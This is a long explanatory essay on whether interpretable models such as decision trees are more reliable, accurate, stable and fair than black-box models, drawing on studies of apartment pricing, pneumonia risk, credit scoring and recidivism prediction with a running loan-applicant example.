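The researchers who spotted the asthma rule had time to study it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary users are better at catching a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance.

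The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights the model gave its features, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and hiding the weights did not change the predictions, so any difference between these groups had to come from whether they saw the weights.

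In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced both far too high.

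| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

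People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they evidently understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. Having any model improved estimates for ordinary apartments but worsened them for the two-bathroom one, the only unusual apartment with a known price.

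Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd number of bathrooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. Guessing the model's prediction first might also have fixed a high price in their minds. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still did worse. When a message told them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared. This is consistent with the display having distracted them but does not prove it.

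These results are a serious problem for the third premise, but they may not apply to the lender's tree. The participants were not experts, and the researchers warn that decision trees, professional users or other tasks could give different results. A tree with three questions has fewer numbers to distract anyone. But an officer who sees that an applicant has a higher income can approve the loan without looking at the payment record, so a tree might make an unusual application easier to miss. The experiments did not test that.

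The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the model's weights, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say that this would have been harder with a black box. Reading a model therefore seems to help someone searching for its faults more than someone using it to work through a series of cases. To benefit from its readable tree, the lender should probably have a specialist examine the tree before use and program the computer to flag unusual applications. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking users for their own estimates before showing them the model.

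*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) reports that research with clinicians is also mixed. In several studies, an algorithm's faulty diagnoses misled clinicians. In another, medical students learned from highlighted areas of images to notice signs they would otherwise have missed. The highlights came from post-hoc methods, not readable models, and Grote knew of no study that tested whether such methods help medical professionals in realistic clinical conditions.

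### Repairing the model

Once someone has found a defect, some readable models are easier to correct than others. In the additive model for pneumonia, each graph averages zero across the training patients, so removing the asthma graph does not change the other graphs or the average risk score. Trees are harder to correct because changing a question near the root affects every path below it, and the same faulty pattern may appear in several branches. The lender's tree is small enough that this does not matter. The lender could add the question about missed payments to the higher-income branch and send those applicants to a loan officer.

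The right correction can be hard to determine. The pneumonia records contained few asthma patients who had gone without aggressive care, so they could not show how dangerous pneumonia is for these patients without it. Setting the weight to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, although these patients are at higher risk. A positive weight is more sensible, but its size has to come from medical judgement or new evidence.

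The repair would probably also lower the model's test accuracy. Asthma patients died less often in the old records, so a model that rates them as high-risk will fit those records less well. A hospital that chose its model by test accuracy alone would reject the safer version.

Rudin's main example of successful repair is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, in which she took part. The data included engineers' free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. When the researchers compared algorithms on a fixed version of the data, performance differed by at most 1%. They gained much more by interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. The most accurate models they found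 were small ones with meaningful features, built up over several rounds.

Rudin concludes that interpretability can improve accuracy, rather than reduce it as people often assume. A comparison on a fixed data set misses this benefit because it ends before anyone has learned from the results. The lender could benefit in this way if an analyst noticed that applicants with "zero years" in their job did surprisingly well and discovered that staff had entered zero for retired people.

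The case is persuasive about how good modellers work, but it is one participant's account and gives no figure for the improvement. No second team tried to clean up the same data with black-box models. Such a team might have found some of the same errors by studying the cases its model got wrong. The project supports the fourth premise where the readers are skilled, know the field and have permission to change the model. A loan officer who notices a fault but has nobody to report it to cannot make the tree more reliable.

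### Reliability without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Grote credits the philosopher Alex John London with basing an argument about medical AI on cases like this. London argues that in medicine, as in machine learning, people can often produce effective tools before they understand the causes involved. He therefore thinks hospitals should judge a model like any other treatment, ideally by randomised trials, and that a properly validated model may remain a black box.

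Medical history also shows that convincing explanations can be wrong. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer because removing more tissue seemed certain to reduce the chance of recurrence, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because an expert who edits a model when one of its patterns looks wrong may be removing a true pattern, and can find out only by testing.

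In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a general version of this view for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. A simulation may involve far more steps than anybody could check, but they argue that researchers can still be justified in believing its results if the process is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

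Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable, and all of them could apply to the lender's forest:

- Verification and validation, which check that the software does what its designers specified and that its results match the world.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in quite different ways agree.
- The history of successes and failures with similar methods.
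- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

They also require researchers to be able to defend these methods. If the lender relies on a validation procedure, it needs reasons to think the procedure works. They admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

The pneumonia case is a hard test for their list of reliability checks. The predictions for asthma patients would have passed validation on held-out records. Robustness analysis would have added false confidence, since the rules, the logistic regression and the later additive model all found the same misleading pattern. They agreed because they had learned from patients who received the same kind of care. Expert knowledge exposed the problem only because the experts could read the rule.

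A reliabilist can answer that the validation was the wrong kind. Durán and Formanek define validation in terms of a model's intended use, and old records do not show what happens when a model decides who goes home. The project was planning a clinical trial that could have shown this, but the researchers held the neural networks back because they feared a trial would harm patients. Reading a model can reveal some dangers before anyone is exposed to them, which a record of past results cannot do.

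Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that transparency can justify too much. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it achieved an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán points out that someone could trace exactly how the network got from facial measurements to the label "criminal" and still have no justification for believing the label. People need scientific standards from outside the model to judge it.

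The example shows that understanding a model's calculations is not enough to make its conclusions credible, but it is a weaker objection to reading models. If the lender's tree used the distance between an applicant's eyes, anyone who read it would know something was wrong. They would be using outside knowledge, as Durán requires, but they could apply it only because they could see what the tree used. Durán accepts in a note that a defender of explanations could reply along these lines.

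In *Against Interpretability* (summarised by Pedeferri, 2021), Maya Krishnan goes further and questions whether black boxes are a distinct problem at all. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it to serve another goal, such as avoiding discrimination. In her view, they should state that goal and look for the best way to reach it, which may not involve interpreting anything. This is good advice for reliability. If the lender wants to be sure that no one with a missed payment gets an automatic loan, it can put a separate check in front of any model, even a secret one. The advice is less useful for problems like the asthma rule, where nobody yet knew what to check for.

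### When conditions change

Grote's main reply to London is that trials of models are weaker evidence of performance elsewhere than drug trials are. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that the results will hold elsewhere, although philosophers dispute how far this is justified. A model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the patients, the cameras or the way staff label the data differ. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. One model detected diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists under training conditions, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting.

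Some models are especially vulnerable because they have learned a shortcut. Grote describes a study of neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. These clues may be absent at another hospital. If developers can see that a model uses them, they can predict the failure.

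Even so, Grote holds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings. Larger and more varied training data can help a black box work in them, although privacy rules make medical data hard to collect. A readable model may still fail, because its users also need to know how conditions have changed. In Thailand, for example, understanding the model would not have improved the lighting. Grote prefers interpretable models in medicine because they may perform consistently across settings, but doubts that a simple decision tree could replace a neural network where the network does extremely well, as it often does with images.

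*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable models more directly, responding to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments on both sides finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. This distinction makes sense if a clinician can catch some of the errors, though the apartment experiments suggest that people often won't.

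The closure of a large factory could cause a distribution shift for the lender. Many reliable borrowers would have to change jobs, and those with lower incomes would reach Rosa's leaf, where the tree refuses everyone. A manager who knows the tree's three questions could foresee this as soon as the closure was announced. A lender with a forest could test the forest on invented applications with shorter job histories, but only if someone already suspected that job history was the problem.

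Neither model's track record would be a good way to find the mistake. The lender learns about its bad loans when borrowers stop paying, but people it refuses never get the chance to repay. The model could therefore look as reliable as ever while refusing people who would have repaid. To find these wrong refusals, the lender would have to approve some of the applicants anyway or find out how they fared with other lenders.

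## How accurate and how stable decision trees are

Suppose the lender reads its tree and finds nothing wrong, but a black box would make 30 fewer mistakes per thousand applicants. The black box is the more reliable model in the plainest sense. The lender would also find it hard to rely on a tree whose questions changed each time the lender retrained it on new records. Researchers have measured accuracy and stability on many data sets.

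### The disputed trade-off

Rudin argues that readable models need not predict less well than black boxes, though many people assume they must. She reproduces a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain, and points out that the axes have no units and the chart isn't based on data. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, from 1984, with a neural network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

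Her own claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables where each column stands for something people understand, such as income or age. She writes that on well-prepared data of this kind, complex methods such as neural networks, random forests and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

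Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS partly supports the claim. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar false positive and false negative rates. But COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it from surveys, without a standard learning algorithm. Matching it does not show that three rules could match the best black box.

A 2018 contest run by FICO was a better test. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read from start to finish. The model sorts the features into groups, turns each group into a small risk score and combines the scores. It was 73.8% accurate, compared with about 73% for the best black box, and it won a prize. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's paper, attributes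 the close result to the data. Each of the 23 features already had a clear meaning, so an algorithm did not need to construct better ones, and most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data.

The contest is a good counterexample to the idea that readable models must be less accurate, but it is not evidence about trees because the winning model was additive. An additive model can add up small amounts of evidence from all 23 features, whereas a tree with four leaves uses at most three and gives everyone at a leaf the same prediction.

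### How far single trees fall behind

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. They limited greedy trees to a depth of six because deeper ones typically have hundreds of nodes or more.

The results depended on the type of outcome the models had to predict. On 137 data sets with a numerical outcome, such as the amount a borrower will repay, explainable boosting machines came first. These are additive models fitted by boosting, much like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Trees were in the lowest of three groups, along with plain linear models. On 79 data sets with a yes–no outcome, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The results of the other methods, including trees, overlapped too much to rank them clearly.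 Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from properties of the data, such as the number of cases and the balance between the two outcomes, but could not do so reliably.

Trees also did relatively worse in the numerical tasks when conditions changed. The researchers trained each model without the cases in one quarter of the range of outcomes, for instance the highest, and then tested it on those cases. A tree predicts the average of the training cases at a leaf, so unlike a linear formula, it can never predict a value higher than any in its training data.

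GOSDT's optimal trees were much smaller than greedy trees but very slightly less accurate, and they took about a hundred times as long to train. Van der Linden and colleagues found a similar pattern, with CART trees of unlimited depth five times as large as optimal trees of depth five.

These results suggest that a lender predicting repayment would lose little accuracy by choosing a tree over most other readable models. They don't show how much accuracy the lender would lose by insisting on a readable model, because Billa and colleagues tested no black boxes.

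In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) compared trees directly with black boxes on 17 data sets, each with at most 2,500 cases, from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for prediction from tables. The black boxes included XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and TabPFN v2, a tabular foundation model. TabPFN v2 is a neural network already trained on a vast number of mostly artificial tables. Given the lender's old records and new applications, it predicts the applications' outcomes without further training.

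The researchers also had GPT-5, a large language model, build trees using software tools that inspect, prune and replace branches. Each tree took at most ten minutes to build and cost at most 30 cents. The finished tree works without GPT-5, so people can read and apply it like any other decision tree. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| Data set | Tuned CART tree | Tree built by GPT-5 | XGBoost | TabPFN v2 |
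|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.788 | 0.761 |
| Diabetes | 0.779 | 0.799 | 0.839 | 0.846 |
| Blood donation | 0.698 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.742 |
| Marketing campaign | 0.799 | 0.820 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| Average of all eight yes–no data sets | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The German credit data set has 1,000 records, the same number as the lender's data. Given one good payer and one bad payer, XGBoost would rank them correctly 79% of the time and the tuned CART tree 70%. Yakushev and colleagues tuned CART for accuracy rather than small size, so a tree short enough to read might do even worse. GPT-5's trees closed about a quarter of the average gap between CART and XGBoost. Some of that gain may come from memorization, since the data sets are public and could have been in GPT-5's training data.

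The gap in accuracy varies widely between datasets. On the blood donation data, a tree trained with another method, TAO, scored 0.774 and beat both black boxes. For insurance costs, the tuned CART tree had a slightly smaller typical error than either black box, although the difference could be due to chance. For the noise from a wing section, the CART tree's error was almost three times TabPFN's. Noise varies smoothly with speed and angle, and a tree can only approximate a smooth curve in steps.

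AUC is also a harsh measure for small trees. The lender's tree has an AUC of 0.81 on its own training data. In 19% of pairs of one good and one bad payer, both people are at the same leaf, so the tree cannot rank them and AUC counts the pair as half right. These ties matter if the lender wants to charge riskier borrowers more, but less if it only approves or refuses loans.

Black-box models for tabular data have improved since Rudin wrote. On the 51 data sets in *TabArena*, neural networks and foundation models did as well as boosted trees or better. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists explainable boosting machines and logistic regression among the benchmark's methods, but no single tree. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan default data sets. Two recent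 foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their advantage was largest where there were few records or few defaults. A lender with only 1,000 past applicants might therefore gain more from such a model than a large bank would.

No black-box model scores highest on every data set. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 data sets. But on MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports 0.819 for XGBoost and 0.792 for TabPFN-3.

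These results count against a strong reading of Rudin's claim, on the kind of data she had in mind. Single trees, including those built by methods much newer than CART, usually predict less accurately than the best black boxes. Her more careful claim, that the trade-off is not inevitable, is still sound. Additive models have a better record than single trees, since one matched the black boxes in the FICO contest and another slightly beat a random forest on the pneumonia data. Benchmarks with fixed data also don't measure any improvement a team makes by reading its model and then correcting the data, as Rudin's team did with New York's electricity records.

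### Images, free text and open-ended diagnosis

A readable tree needs meaningful features, but a photograph consists of millions of brightness values. Nobody could learn much from a path that tested whether one pixel was darker than another. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images and that sparsity makes no sense for pixels, but she argues for neural networks that contain a readable step. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they came from. However, a deep network still calculates the similarities, so the whole model would fail Lipton's test of simulatability.

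Free text raises the same difficulty. People can turn a letter into features, such as whether it mentions a lost job, much as Breiman's project turned mass spectra into 1,500 yes–no questions. But the tree can then use only the features somebody thought to record, whereas a large language model can use the whole letter.

Open-ended diagnosis has no short list of questions or possible answers. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A decision tree for this task would need at least one leaf for every disease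 and a path for each way of reaching that diagnosis, so it would be far too big to read.

Rudin wrote that she had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. This kind of diagnosis now seems to need one, if the results hold for real patients.

### Many trees with almost the same score

Rudin's explanation for why simple models sometimes match complex ones relies on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given class that do almost as well as the best one. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder.

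Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, define the set for decision trees using the kind of score that optimal-tree programs minimise, the share of errors plus a penalty λ for each leaf. With a depth limit d and a margin ε (epsilon), the set is

R = all trees t of depth at most d with score(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest score

At λ = 0.02, the lender's tree scores 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27. The three-leaf tree without the job question makes more errors but has fewer leaves, and also scores 0.21 + 0.06 = 0.27. If no tree scores lower, a margin of ε = 0.03 admits every tree that scores up to 0.278, so both trees are in the set.

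Rudin starts from the fact that a limited amount of data cannot identify one model as the best. Many models will be about equally accurate while making different predictions. If there are enough of them, and they are varied enough, simpler models can probably approximate some of them closely and would then be about as accurate. Accurate readable models should therefore exist for many problems, although finding them may take a lot of computation.

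The argument depends on three conditions. First, the set has to be large. This is more likely when outcomes are noisy, because even the best model then makes many mistakes and others can easily come close. Predicting loan repayment is noisy in a way that telling a sparrow from a finch in a clear photograph is not. Second, the models have to be varied, since a million slight variations on one complicated model would not help. Third, the margin has to be small, because every model qualifies if the margin is wide enough. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, since different algorithms often perform alike on the same data. That is reasonable evidence that the set is large, but weaker evidence that it contains a small tree.

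Two programs, TreeFARMS from 2022 and the more recent SORTeD, can list every near-optimal tree, so researchers no longer have to guess how many there are. With only 20 yes–no features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four to search, and the time and memory the programs need can grow exponentially with the depth and the number of features.

PRAXIS, a program by Heile and colleagues, saves time by approximating. For each possible question, it quickly builds a fairly good tree that starts with that question. If the tree's score is outside the margin, PRAXIS drops the question. Otherwise it searches both branches in the same way, and whenever it finds a better subtree on one side, it allows more errors on the other. It can miss a good tree if the quickly built tree is much worse than the best one starting with the same question.

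On a credit data set with 30,000 records and 225 yes–no features, PRAXIS took 26 seconds and SORTeD took 18 hours. PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average in the cases where Heile and colleagues could compare its results with the complete list. On two other data sets, it found more than a million trees that scored better than the best one from RESPLIT, an approximate method from 2025.

These counts support the first part of Rudin's argument, because many trees often fit the data about as well as the best one. They don't show that trees can match black boxes, because the programs compare each tree with the best tree, while Rudin's version of the set compares models with a leading black box, such as boosted trees. On the German credit data, a million trees could perform almost as well as the best tree and still perform much worse than XGBoost.

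With a long list of good trees, the lender could pick one that avoids a feature it distrusts or one its loan officers find sensible. Rudin regards this flexibility as an advantage.

But of the two trees that tie at 0.27, the four-leaf tree refuses Rosa and the three-leaf tree approves her. They also disagree about everyone else at her leaf, which held 120 of the 1,000 past applicants. The lender can't choose between the trees by score, so Rosa's loan may depend on which one the program happened to return. Heile and colleagues count trees without counting their disagreements about people, and many of a million trees may differ only in details that affect few applicants.

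### Why retraining can change the whole tree

A large Rashomon set also tends to make trees unstable, because a few new records can change which tree ranks first. Greedy trees are especially unstable because each question determines which people the later questions have to separate.

Suppose the lender's records also include savings. Of the 500 applicants with savings above some threshold, 449 repaid, and of the other 500, 261 did. A greedy program compares the average impurity after splitting on savings with the average after splitting on income, and chooses the split with the lower average.

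| First question | Average impurity | After two more defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Income above the threshold? | 0.3396 | 0.3428 |
| Savings above the threshold? | 0.3411 | 0.3413 |

In the original records, income separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted slightly better than savings does, so the first question is about income. Suppose that two of the borrowers who repaid, both with higher incomes and low savings, had defaulted instead. The first question would then be about savings, so changing two outcomes in 1,000 would change the root of the tree. Every later question would have to separate different groups of people, and the program might choose different questions throughout. If Rosa has good savings, the new tree might approve her after the first question.

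Breiman found in 2001 that removing a random 2–3% of the training data (20 or 30 records for the lender) could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on test cases. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023), Bertsimas and Digalakis write that stability was the main reason Breiman developed random forests, in which a vote among many trees smooths out the differences between them.

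The vote also improves accuracy. On a heart disease data set, *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (2025) reports that a single tree was about 8 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new cases. For forests, boosted trees and other combinations of trees, the gap was under 3 points, and they classified about 85–87% of new cases correctly. A single tree fits chance patterns in its training data, and these partly cancel out when many trees are combined. A lender that insists on one readable tree therefore can't use the usual remedy for instability and lower accuracy.

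Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) compared trees with other readable models in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*. They trained each kind of model 50 times on each of ten data sets, leaving out a tenth of the records each time, and checked whether the model kept using the same features. Linear models were the most stable and trees were among the least stable, but the order was roughly reversed for accuracy.

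The contrast is probably exaggerated. Ridge regression, one of the linear models, gives nearly every feature some weight, so the set of features it uses can hardly change even if the weights do. The CART trees had no depth limit and were probably much larger than any tree a lender would show applicants. When Guidotti and Ruggieri varied the size of trees from another program, C4.5, the smaller trees also varied less in size from one run to the next.

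A retrained tree can use different features and still make mostly the same decisions. If income and savings usually rise together, a tree that starts with savings may approve almost the same people as one that starts with income. Rosa mainly cares whether the decision about her changes. Someone who reads the tree to learn what predicts repayment has more reason to worry when the features change, because a feature that disappears after retraining may never have been very important.

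### Choosing a more stable tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis look for a single tree whose questions change little when new data arrive. They worry that doctors may stop trusting a model that looks different after every update. In one example, they trained one tree on half the records of patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, and another on all of them. The first tree had a depth of four and used five features, while the second had a depth of two and used two features.

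They measure such changes by comparing the trees' paths. Two paths are far apart if they cover different ranges of the features or lead to different predictions. A program pairs the paths of one tree with those of the other to minimize the total distance, and adds a penalty for each unpaired path. The order of questions within a path does not matter, so two trees with the same rules in a different order count as identical.

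The method then has four steps:

1. Train many trees on random samples from an early part of the data.
2. Train a second collection in the same way on all the data.
3. For each tree in the second collection, measure its average distance from the first collection and its AUC on held-out cases.
4. Discard every tree that another one beats on one measure and at least equals on the other, then choose from the rest, of which there are about five on average.

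A tree with a small average distance resembles many of the trees that other samples produce, so retraining is less likely to change it much. In the sarcoma example, the trees chosen this way used the same features before and after the new data arrived, and only one threshold changed, by about 7% of the feature's range.

Across six medical data sets, the most stable of the remaining trees was on average 38% closer to the earlier collection than the most accurate one was. Its AUC was 4.6% lower (0.763 instead of 0.80), and it was smaller, with about 44 nodes instead of 56.

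However, the new method produced both of the trees in that comparison. On three of the six data sets, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than CART trees chosen by ordinary cross-validation. A hospital that now uses cross-validation might therefore gain stability and lose little or no accuracy by switching. The trees are still rather big. One with 44 nodes has about 22 leaves, twice as many as the largest tree in the comprehension study by Piltaver and colleagues.

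Exact search may also make trees more stable. Bertsimas and Digalakis note that optimal trees change less than greedy ones when the data change, especially if the number of features is reduced first, but they do still change.

### Applicants close to a threshold

Trees can also be sensitive to small differences between applicants, even without retraining. Two people with a missed payment might have incomes just above and just below the lender's threshold. One reaches a leaf where 90% of past applicants repaid, and the other a leaf where 30% did, although their real chances of repaying are probably almost the same. A logistic regression would give them nearly equal probabilities, but the lender would still need a cutoff for approval. Small errors in applicants' records can have the same effect.

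Bertsimas and Digalakis cite several methods for building robust trees, which are designed to withstand such errors. A common approach assumes that each recorded value could be wrong by up to a certain amount, and counts a case as an error if any change within that limit would lead to a wrong prediction. A program that minimises these worst-case errors tends to put thresholds where few applicants have values close to them, but the resulting tree may make more mistakes on the values as recorded. The lender could instead keep its present tree and have a loan officer decide the cases near a threshold.

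## The argument that a transparent model is a fairer one

An accurate and stable tree may still refuse many more applicants who would repay from one group than from another. People who expect transparent models to be fairer rely on two arguments. The procedural argument is that a lender with an open rule can give reasons, applicants can contest them, and anyone can check that the rule applies to everyone alike. The outcome argument is that people who can read a model will see any bias in it and can remove it. A lender could follow a fair procedure and still produce unequal results, so evidence for one argument does little to support the other.

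### Kinds of fairness

Procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision, while outcome fairness concerns who gets loans and who suffers from mistakes. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, distinguish both from perceived fairness, which is whether people feel fairly treated. They also discuss informational fairness, which depends on how well the decision maker explains its decisions to the people affected.

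Outcome fairness can be individual or group fairness. Individual fairness requires similar decisions about similar people, so someone has to decide which similarities count. The lender's tree meets this requirement if people count as similar only when they give the same answers to its three questions, but not if two people with incomes just above and just below the threshold also count as similar. Group fairness compares rates, such as the share of applicants approved, between groups defined by a trait such as race or sex.

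### Reasons that people can check and contest

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, report that he noticed the mistake on his form only after the decision, and couldn't get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score. They conclude that defendants need to see the scoring method as well as the data, and that transparency is a kind of procedural fairness in itself.

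Rosa would be in a better position. Suppose the lender had recorded 14 months in her job instead of 26. She could use the tree to show that she was refused the loan because of the mistake. If the lender had instead recorded a missed payment that never happened, she could see that correcting it would make no difference until she had been in the job for two years.

Mistakes in the data are also unfair to individuals, whatever group they belong to. At the 1% typing-error rate discussed earlier, 73% of COMPAS forms would contain a mistake, so two identical defendants could get different bail or parole decisions by chance, as Rudin notes. Publishing a model does not prevent such mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian case in which the scoring system was simple and transparent, but someone typed in a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was. The defendant went free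 before his trial and murdered a bystander.

Deck and colleagues cite a broader standard from Leventhal, who divided procedural fairness into consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and correctability. A readable tree helps with some of these. A computer would apply a secret tree just as consistently, but outsiders can confirm this only if they know the rule. Correctability also requires an appeal process, because Rosa's proof of a mistake is useless if nobody at the lender will look at it. As for ethicality, the tree doesn't include the reasons for its standards, so Rosa can see that the lender requires two years in the job but not why one year isn't enough.

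The procedural argument is therefore fairly sound, as long as the people affected can see the rule and have somewhere to complain. The outcome argument is more ambitious, and many researchers have made it loosely.

### Seven claims in 175 papers

Deck and colleagues collected 175 papers published since 2016 that connect explainable AI with fairness. They count both readable models and post-hoc explanations as explainable AI. They sorted the papers' claims into seven types and looked for weaknesses in each.

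| Claim | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| Explanations make a system fair | It doesn't specify a kind of fairness. An open model can be unfair, and statistics alone can show that a closed one has equal approval rates |
| They let people report on fairness | Knowing how much a model uses race or sex does not settle whether groups get equal rates |
| They reveal where unfairness comes from | The analysis needs a definition of fairness, and often untested assumptions about causes |
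| They help people reduce unfairness | Removing a protected feature leaves its proxies, and may harm the group it was meant to help |
| They help people judge fairness | Explanations can mislead, and the people affected often cannot check them |
| They make people feel more fairly treated | The feeling is not a benefit if the treatment is unfair |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | There is little evidence that people with explanations correct a model's unfair advice |

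The survey covers what researchers say, so it cannot show how often each claim is true. Many of the objections concern two popular post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A path through the lender's tree is a true account of the decision, so objections about false explanations don't apply to it. But the objections about proxies and undefined fairness do, as the loan example shows.

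### A gap that readers of the tree cannot see

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 past applicants belong to group A, which is better off on average, and 400 to group D, which is disadvantaged. The tree never uses group membership. At each leaf, the two groups repaid at the same rate.

| Leaf | Decision | Group A | Group D | Repaid, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Approve | 360 | 140 | 90% |
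| Lower income, a missed payment | Refuse | 90 | 110 | 30% |
| Lower income, no missed payment, two years or more in the job | Approve | 102 | 78 | 83% |
| Lower income, no missed payment, less than two years in the job | Refuse | 48 | 72 | 42% |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines four common measures of group fairness for risk scores in criminal justice. When these measures are applied to loans, the tree is fair by some and unfair by others.

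| Measure | What should be equal | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of applicants approved | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| Error rate balance | Share of good payers refused | 10.3% | 24.8% |
| Error rate balance | Share of bad payers approved | 36.8% | 18.5% |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repaid | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Calibration | Repayment rate at each leaf | Same | Same |

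The tree rejects 47 of the 456 good payers in group A and 63 of the 254 in group D, so a good payer in group D is more than twice as likely to be rejected. Yet approved applicants repaid at almost the same rate in both groups, about 88%.

The gap arises because income is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about group membership. In group A, 60% of applicants have the higher income, compared with 35% in group D. If 60% of group D had it and nothing else changed, the group's approval rate would be 72%, five points below group A's. Income still predicts repayment in this example, and the lender isn't using it to hide a reliance on group membership. Once an applicant's leaf is known, group membership would add nothing to the predictions.

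Nobody could discover the gap by reading the three questions, because it depends on who applies. If another lender in a second town used the same tree, but 60% of the people at every leaf belonged to group A and 40% to group D, both groups there would have an approval rate of 68%. The gap would be 22.5 points in the first town and zero in the second, even though the tree is the same.

To calculate the gap, the lender needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and it may not. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, point out that American credit law limits the demographic data lenders can collect about applicants. They argue that in mortgage lending, this kind of protection supports discrimination.

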